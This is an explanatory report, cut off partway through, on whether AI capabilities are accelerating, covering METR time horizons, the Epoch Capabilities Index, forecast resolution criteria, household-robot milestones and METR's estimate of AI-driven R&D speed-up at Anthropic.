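# Is AI progress accelerating, and how have forecasts of household robots changed since 2023?

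## What it means for progress to accelerate

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth in what AI systems can do. Since 2023 people have argued about whether that growth is speeding up, but they have meant different things by it. Some mean scores on tests of mathematics and programming. Others mean that AI companies now use AI to build the next AI, which makes the work go faster. Many people outside the field would rather judge by something they can see, such as a robot that folds the laundry. Progress can be much faster by one of these measures than by another. For example, a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code, may improve a great deal at mathematics in a year when robots hardly improve at loading a dishwasher.

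The claim that AI progress is getting faster is unclear without a scale for measuring progress. Forecasts that home robots will arrive by a certain year, such as 2030, are also unclear unless they state exactly what will have happened by then.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a technology is how good it is on a given date. The rate is how much the level changes per month or year, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. For example, a car travelling at a steady 60 miles an hour is moving fast but not accelerating.

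METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the best system's horizon is 10 minutes and doubles every six months, to 20, 40 and then 80 minutes. The gains are 10, 20 and 40 minutes, so a graph in minutes bends upwards. Growth with a constant doubling time is called exponential. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis stands for a doubling, it makes a straight line and shows no acceleration.

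Progress accelerates on a logarithmic scale only if the doubling time shrinks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when AI will outdo the best human programmers, models this with a simple rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Here is the invented series under both assumptions.

| Task length | Month reached, constant doubling time | Month reached, each doubling 10% shorter |
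|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 40 minutes | 12 | 11.4 |
| 80 minutes | 18 | 16.3 |
| 10,240 minutes (about a month of full-time work) | 60 | 39.1 |

After three doublings, the two paths are less than two months apart, a gap that one delayed product release could hide. After ten doublings, the gap is 21 months. Doublings on the second path take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 60 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within five years. No real technology will do that, but this five-year limit explains why people who extrapolate these curves care so much about a 10% change in the doubling time.

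Lifland gave a shrinking doubling time a 45% chance, a constant one 45% and a lengthening one 10%; Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. Those figures leave out any help that AI might give to AI research. They argued partly from METR's recent data, which showed faster doubling, and partly from a hunch that, for a person, the step from one-month to two-month projects takes less added skill than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. A reply from the forecasters' side granted that the data barely separate the two hypotheses and relied instead on the argument about skill. That concession looks right, because the two columns of the table stay close at first.

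### The choice of scale

Whether the invented series accelerates depends on whether you count minutes or doublings, and neither choice is a mistake. Converting minutes to seconds multiplies every value by the same number, so a straight line stays straight. An uneven scale, such as a logarithmic one, can turn a line into a curve or a curve into a line.

The problem is worse with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores usually run from 0% to 100%. A system that improves at a steady pace will score near zero while the tasks are too hard for it, then climb steeply, then level off once it can do most of them. Its scores will therefore seem to show progress accelerating and then slowing, even though the pace never changed. You also can't simply join the scores from one benchmark to those from the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to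 Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master a new benchmark almost as soon as it appears, somebody writes a harder one, and the scores on the two are not comparable. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), similarly says that evaluations are falling behind the progress they are meant to measure.

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high benchmark score indicates general ability only if the system did not train on the test material and has learned the concept the test is meant to measure. The first condition is hard to check because developers train on so much of the internet. A score can mislead even when the system has not trained on the test material. Language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but, as Second Thoughts points out, were still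 useless for most tasks.

Single tests do not stay useful for long, so Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are a convention, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, a later model, scores 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Systems with horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes might therefore score 130, 135, 140 and 145. A chart of these four systems could curve sharply upwards if it showed time horizons and form a straight line if it showed ECI scores. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but the spacing depends on the statistical model that turns test scores into points, and a different statistical model could space the same systems differently.

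A dispute over METR's data shows how the choice of scale can affect whether progress appears to be slowing. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons themselves, using the same 15 leading models. They estimated that growth had already begun to slow, with the curve's inflection point on June 6, 2025. Their curve had a far smaller average squared error than METR's (about 27 against 340). But they measured error in raw time, so missing the newest model's horizon by an hour counts more than any possible miss on the early models. METR's method gives an error by a factor of two the same weight whether the model is old or new. Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that the two fits are not directly comparable.

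Later results count against their S-curve. A curve of that shape levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so it left room for only one more doubling after June 2025. METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, rose from about five hours to about twelve, which alone is more than a doubling. The more modest claim, that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an eventual plateau, still holds.

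### Jumps, changes of slope and feedback loops

Suppose an index reads 130, 135 and 140 at half-year intervals, and then 150. That last reading fits at least three patterns, and only later readings can distinguish them. If the rise was a one-off jump, the next two readings will be 155 and 160, which is the old pace from a higher starting point. If the slope has changed for good, they will be 160 and 170. If there is a feedback loop, in which each gain speeds the next, and every gain is 50% larger than the last, they will be 165 and about 188.

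The main candidate for a real change since 2023 is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models became common from late 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as generating and comparing several answers in a "chain of thought" before choosing one, and notes that they perform better when they can use more computing on a question. The technique could produce a jump in performance, because the first models to use it are immediately better. It could also make later progress faster, if developers find it easier to improve than earlier techniques.

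Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for both a jump in level and a change in slope. It compares eight candidate curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and one of the eight gives reasoning models a separate line with its own height and slope. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data only, then checked its predictions over the following six months. Several upward-bending curves did well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

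Ge and colleagues suggest instead that steady exponential growth is a series of jumps. They treat a model's ability as the product of its basic language skill and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that the product of an evenly spaced series of such curves keeps growing, at a gradually falling percentage rate, until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then levels off. If AI progresses this way, the line on the logarithmic graph will stay straight only as long as new inventions keep arriving.

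*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the ECI, uses simulated data to test how soon an acceleration could be detected. When simulated progress suddenly doubled its pace, with a realistic amount of noise added, the method detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Epoch AI's web article about the project, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adds that the simulated acceleration was abrupt, whereas a real one might be gradual.

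Feedback needs some care, because ordinary exponential growth already contains it. If *h* is the level and its rate of growth is *kh*, where *k* is a constant, a higher level brings a higher rate and the doubling time never changes. To shrink the doubling time the feedback has to be a little stronger, say *kh* raised to a higher power of *h*:

rate of growth = *k* × *h*^(1 + *e*)

When *e* is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the one before. An *e* of only 0.15 gives the 10% shrinkage in the table above. When *e* is below zero, the doublings get longer even though the loop is running, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

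*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI systems that improve AI systems could in principle push growth above exponential, but that diminishing returns might leave only linear gains from exponentially growing computing power. It notes that "singularity" strictly means hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, though people use the word for any very rapid takeoff. A company whose AI research has sped up may simply have hired more people and bought more chips, so the speed-up alone does not show that a self-improvement loop exists.

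### How forecasts are worded

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. A group's median is usually the middle forecaster's date. Either is a weaker claim than saying the event will happen that year. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a top engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

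That forecast was also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. A conditional forecast can make an event seem more likely than the forecaster thinks it is. For example, someone who gives a capable home robot a 60% chance of ever arriving, and a median of 2040 if it does, gives it only a 30% chance of arriving by 2040.

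Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecasted event has happened. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities and receive scores for accuracy, likens them to a legal contract. In its guidance, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and prefers a question about the country's score in a named report in a named year. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the group's median will combine answers to different questions.

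### Four milestones for a household robot

A household robot here means a machine that does a variety of chores, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner. A forecaster who is asked when robots will do the housework could be predicting any of at least four events.

The earliest and easiest milestone is a video of a robot doing a chore once. The video shows one success out of an unknown number of attempts, often in a room the robot's makers know well. It may also show teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In that case, the video is evidence about the arms and motors but provides almost no evidence about the robot's policy, the learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

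A much harder milestone is doing the chore reliably in homes where nobody has trained or adjusted the robot. Small failure rates add up over the steps of a chore. If a chore has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent failures, it finishes the whole chore about 60% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The next milestone is a household robot going on sale. This depends on a company's decision as much as on the technology, because a company can take orders for a robot that still fails often or needs help from a remote operator. The last milestone is such robots becoming common, perhaps in one household in ten. That requires factories, repair services, safety approval, an affordable price, and people who want a robot at home.

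The order of these milestones is only partly fixed. Robots cannot be common in homes before somebody supplies them, so the forecast probability that they will be common by a given year should never exceed the probability that they will be on sale by then. But they could go on sale years before they work reliably, or years after. A film this year might precede reliable work by two years or by twenty, because the main remaining difficulty is the variety of other people's homes, and the film doesn't show how a robot would perform in them.

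Forecasts of general AI can vary widely with the definition used. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median forecast of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

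## Have AI test scores been rising faster since 2024?

AI test scores have been rising faster since 2024 on the two measures that cover the longest period. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizon has also been doubling more quickly. However, both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and the evidence for a second speed-up in late 2026 comes from a handful of models.

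### How the index and the time horizon work

The ECI gives each AI model one number, for its ability, and each benchmark two numbers, for its difficulty and its steepness. A formula turns these into the score the model should get on that benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is its steepness and e is about 2.718. The formula gives an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 12%, a model at 150 about 88%, and a model at 160 about 98%. Going from 140 to 150 adds about 38 percentage points, but going from 150 to 160 adds only about 10, which is why Epoch AI doesn't just average the raw scores.

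Epoch AI can observe only the scores, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together reproduce them most closely. The index can then compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link those tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Some come from the companies that built the models, which have a reason to publish flattering results. Epoch AI therefore also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, but this does not correct the scores if a company has tuned its model to do well on popular benchmarks.

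Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change the scores of old models. Some scores also have wide margins of error. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a score of 126.2, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, using the logarithm of the time people took as the measure of a task's difficulty. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, or 80% for the stricter version.

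The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the data from early 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and only 1 hour at 80%. The logistic curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it implies that the model would complete 20% of tasks lasting 196 hours (14 × 14). METR can't check that, because the longest task in its collection takes 30 hours.

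### The change in pace

Epoch AI finds that the best available score on the ECI began rising faster in April 2024. In data up to December 2025, it rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterward, an acceleration of 90%. In that data, GPT-4 Turbo led with about 127 points in April 2024, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. At the earlier rate, the top score would have been about 140 by then.

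The figure of 8 points a year depends on the start date. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that it led the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The best score rose by less than 2 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024. If you start in March 2023, progress before April 2024 looks almost flat and the speed-up looks enormous. Starting in late 2021 includes the gains up to GPT-4 and gives nearly 8 points a year, which seems a fairer estimate of the earlier pace.

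In a later analysis with newer scores, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster period to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On this measure, progress sped up and then held a steady pace through June 2026. The best score rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year in the eleven months between o1-mini and GPT-5, and 14.9 in the next ten months, up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

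METR's horizon shows a similar pattern, though its numbers are less precise. In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised test set with more long tasks and fewer flawed ones. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. These periods overlap, and the 196-day figure includes the fast recent models, so doubling before 2024 probably took longer than 196 days.

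In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This probably explains why some people give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours and others 12. The correction has little effect on the trend, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and a horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about eight times in two years. Even if the whole cut fell on the newest models, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts that uses METR's data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the trend since 2023, almost the same as in January.

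The speed-up in METR's data is much more certain than its size. A drop in doubling time from 196 days to 89 would mean progress is 2.2 times as fast. Epoch AI fitted a single change of slope to the same data and found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. Both calculations rest on a small number of leading models, and they use different dates to separate the earlier period from the later one.

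The two measures agree fairly well. As a rough rule, a rise of 5 ECI points goes with one doubling of METR's horizon. The horizon should therefore double every 7.5 months when ECI rises 8 points a year, and every 4 months when it rises 15 points a year. METR's own figures are about six and a half months for the whole series and three to four months for recent models.

However, the 5-point rule is empirical. It isn't derived from a theory of what makes a task long or a test hard, and it could stop working for later models. It worked fairly well for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are 5 points apart on the ECI. The rule predicts one doubling between them, and METR's estimates of about five hours and about twelve hours are 1.3 doublings apart.

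### Eight curves and four measures

A change of slope seen on a graph may be noise in the data. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves is a stricter test. In the formulas below, *y* is the measure of ability, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula for *y* | What it says about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | The rate never changes |
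| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Line with a possible break | A straight line with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The rate keeps rising, faster if *p* is larger |
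| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The rate grows by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Progress becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third was an index Epoch AI built from several sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school competitions to research-level questions. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

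Epoch AI tested each curve on models released after those used to fit it, because a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, even when there is no real pattern behind the improvement. This method is called expanding-window validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and repeated the test until it reached the end of the series. It decided in advance to focus on predictions six months ahead, because a longer test would have used up too much of the data.

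Epoch AI also checked whether the best-fitting curve had come first by chance. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time, and counted how often a different curve fit better. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of good fits. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

Progress on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The two-line model has an advantage over the other seven curves because it uses information about which kind of model each new release is. Several upward-bending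 curves also did about as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up more strongly than it supports any particular shape for that speed-up.

The three measures also overlap. The ECI and the mathematics index share some sets of mathematics problems, so a quirk in those problems would affect both measures.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and the single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit a working program and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. Alternatively, a speed-up may have gone undetected because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

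### Did the models change, or the tests?

Two graphs that bend upwards in the same year might share a flaw, and so not be independent evidence, because the tests behind both changed at about the same time as the models.

Around 2024, researchers produced many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. If these benchmarks make up a growing share of the ECI, reasoning models will climb faster on it than they would have on the old mix. The ECI's formula allows each benchmark its own difficulty and steepness, but it assumes that all the benchmarks measure the same underlying ability and that their curves have the same basic shape. If either assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

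METR's collection also combines two kinds of task. The shortest tasks are single actions that take seconds, and most of the longer ones are whole projects made up of many actions. If a project takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 54% of such projects, and a model at 99% will finish about 82%. On single actions, the two models differ by only two percentage points. Steady improvement in each step could therefore have started to show up as faster overall improvement as the leading models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The result for WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, since that benchmark has only one kind of task and shows no change in the rate of improvement.

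There is good evidence that at least part of the change lies in the models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on the ECI. Less than four weeks later it released DeepSeek-R1, which was made by training the same underlying model to reason and scores 140. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two scores do not overlap. Both scores come from the same index, fitted at the same time, so a gradual change in the tests cannot account for the gap. At the old pace of 8 points a year, a 7-point gain would have taken more than ten months. This comparison doesn't show whether R1 would be equally far ahead on a set of tests with less mathematics and code.

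The timing casts doubt on the idea that reasoning models alone caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's best estimate is that scores on the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Scores for models without reasoning were also rising faster by then. The best score among them barely rose in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a year later. A change in the tests or better training of every kind of model could produce that pattern. Epoch AI warns that the split between reasoning models and the rest is rough, because companies changed several things in the same few months. They let models use more computing power on each answer, and they made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct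 answer.

Companies now release models more often, which can distort the trend because periods with many releases have more influence on a fitted line. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions when it repeated its analysis with one value per day instead of one per release, and with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies may also have shortened the wait between finishing a model and releasing it, which would make scores rise earlier without any faster progress in development. That effect is too small to explain the data, because by June 2026 the best score was about 17 points above where the old rate would have put it, and cutting a whole year from the wait would account for only 8 of those points.

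The main limit on this finding is that the three measures that sped up mainly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes it easy to test models on these subjects and to improve them with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check. In July 2026 it introduced EBR-bench, which has models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes, and it found little sign that they do. The benchmark is too new to show a trend, but the result suggests that some abilities can stay low while the index climbs.

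### The scores of 2026

In the spring of 2026, many people thought AI progress was speeding up for a second time. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out soon after Claude Opus 4.5, and about two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software without human help. Todd checked this impression against the data and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

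Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for Mythos, and outside estimates of about 161 put it close to the existing trend. But on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more programming and more tasks in which the model has to act on its own, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's version at the top of the scale.

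Todd considered four explanations for Mythos. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a period behind. It might be the product of an unusually large training run, which the company couldn't repeat at the same rate; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. The model might have learned a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains. Or AI tools might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most likely but said it was too early to tell.

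He also looked at revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark because customers have to pay. Revenue at the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like acceleration even on a logarithmic scale, but much of it may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold every year and another starts with revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

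Todd listed what to watch to test his view, including whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the ECI trend. They did not clearly beat it. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 would have reached about 160 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in late April 2026, and about 162 when Claude Fable 5 followed in June. The two models scored 161.7 and 162.5, and both trend values are well inside Epoch AI's 90% ranges for those scores.

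Another item was Mythos's horizon at an 80% success rate, which Todd expected to be around 6 hours. He guessed that its 50% horizon would be around 40 hours, longer than any task METR had. Globaia's chart of METR's data shows the leading model at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task, its 50% horizon depends on very few of them, and one more or one fewer success can change it by hours. METR's 50% horizon therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

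The ECI rule can't reliably fill the gap. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 19 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. At 5 points per doubling, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, and no task in METR's collection is a fifth as long. Longer tests are being developed. In MirrorCode, which METR and Epoch AI developed together, models rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, and can work alone for weeks. The best score in July 2026 was 56%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam mentions another METR report, published in November 2026, on improving its benchmarks, but he argues that even good benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work at OpenAI and Google.

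In the autumn the ECI did rise above its trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, a score of 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The earlier trend of 14 points a year would have put them at about 165 and 168. The 5-point gain from Astra to Fable 5.2 took a little over two months, and would have taken more than four at the earlier pace. Bogaart and colleagues confirm that Fable 5.2 is above the trend that held before Astra, but add that it is only one data point. Later in November a second company reached the same level, according to the blogger Zvi, who reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the index.

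Epoch AI changed the index over the same months, adding seven benchmarks in the summer and switching to a Bayesian method in November. The new method produces better-founded ranges and lets Epoch AI state the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 6 points. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate support for acceleration, reporting METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

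Models released by May 2027 should show which of three explanations is right. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are outliers and the old trend still holds, the best new models that month should score about 175, barely above November's leaders. If scores jumped once in the autumn and then returned to the old pace, they should score about 181. If the pace has doubled, they should score about 188. Epoch AI's ranges for the leading models of mid-2026 extended about 3 points either way, so these gaps should be large enough to tell the three cases apart, unless the index changes again.

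## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence of how large the effect is. The case is weaker for the industry as a whole. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until autumn 2025, mostly because of AI. But AI still appears to fail about one time in five on research tasks that take a person 9 to 16 minutes, based on figures from OpenAI and Google.

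AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up that comes from using AI to do the work, rather than from extra staff, chips or data. Estimating it takes data from inside a company, because a graph of test scores looks the same whatever caused the speed-up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, and they reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave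 it free use of its models.

METR also saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

METR's most precise figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything its staff saw, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

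METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Some of METR's team still disagree with the estimate, but most of those who worked on the project came to accept it. Their change of mind is modest evidence for the estimate, since they weren't trying to confirm an existing belief.

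### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

A figure like 1.9 comes from plotting each Anthropic model's score against its date and dividing the slope after October 2025 by the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread in which a reader redrew METR's graph, gives the later slope as about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

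The result depends on using October 2025 as the dividing line. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the data will tend to pick the point where the graph bends most, which exaggerates the difference between the two slopes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it did the analysis in other ways. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. This range is wider than the 95% interval and is probably a better guide to how uncertain the result is.

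One year is also a short time over which to measure a slope, especially if scores jump during that year. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, plus a single jump of 7 points halfway through the last year. If the models are evenly spread over that year, a straight line fitted to their scores will rise by about 25.5 points a year. That would look like a speed-up of 1.7 times, although the pace was the same before and after the jump.

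Claude Mythos Preview may have been a jump of this kind. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the scores well. Including a jump therefore lowers the estimate of acceleration but does not eliminate it, and dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone.

The newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that the pace has stayed the same apart from a step up with Mythos, though Zvi concedes that you can argue this if you look only at public models. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card, the technical document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

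Including unreleased models could make the slope too steep if a company dates its old models by their release and its new ones by the end of training, because the new ones would appear too early on the graph. But the effect would be small. If the last year's gain of 29 points took twelve months and the graph showed it taking eleven, the slope would be 9% too steep.

### Anthropic compared with other companies

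When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores would be a poor guide to real progress, and 1.9 might be closer to the truth.

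Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. If the leaders gain 15 points a year, a company that starts 8 points behind must gain 23 to draw level in a year, about 1.5 times the leaders' pace. It could do this by adopting methods that others had already found, without any help from its own use of AI.

However, catching up can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 rose above the trend for the whole industry, because by then Anthropic had nobody left to copy. This is evidence of a real acceleration, although it comes from a single model. For the industry as a whole, 1.4 seems a better estimate than 1.9, because it excludes the gains one company made by catching up.

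Like the public index, AECI favours well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Research involves many messy tasks, such as choosing which question to pursue and deciding whether a surprising result is real. But METR also saw some evidence that growth on the index has at times understated growth in practical effects.

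### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute can keep growing without making the slope steeper. If a company uses four times as much every year, and each fourfold increase adds 8 points to its scores, compute adds 8 points every year. To explain a steeper slope, compute would have had to start growing faster, and METR inspected Anthropic's data and was convinced that this had not happened.

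That finding counts against one explanation Todd considered for Mythos in the spring, an unusually large training run. But Anthropic might instead have hired more researchers, paid for better training data or used more computing power on experiments. According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much came from AI.

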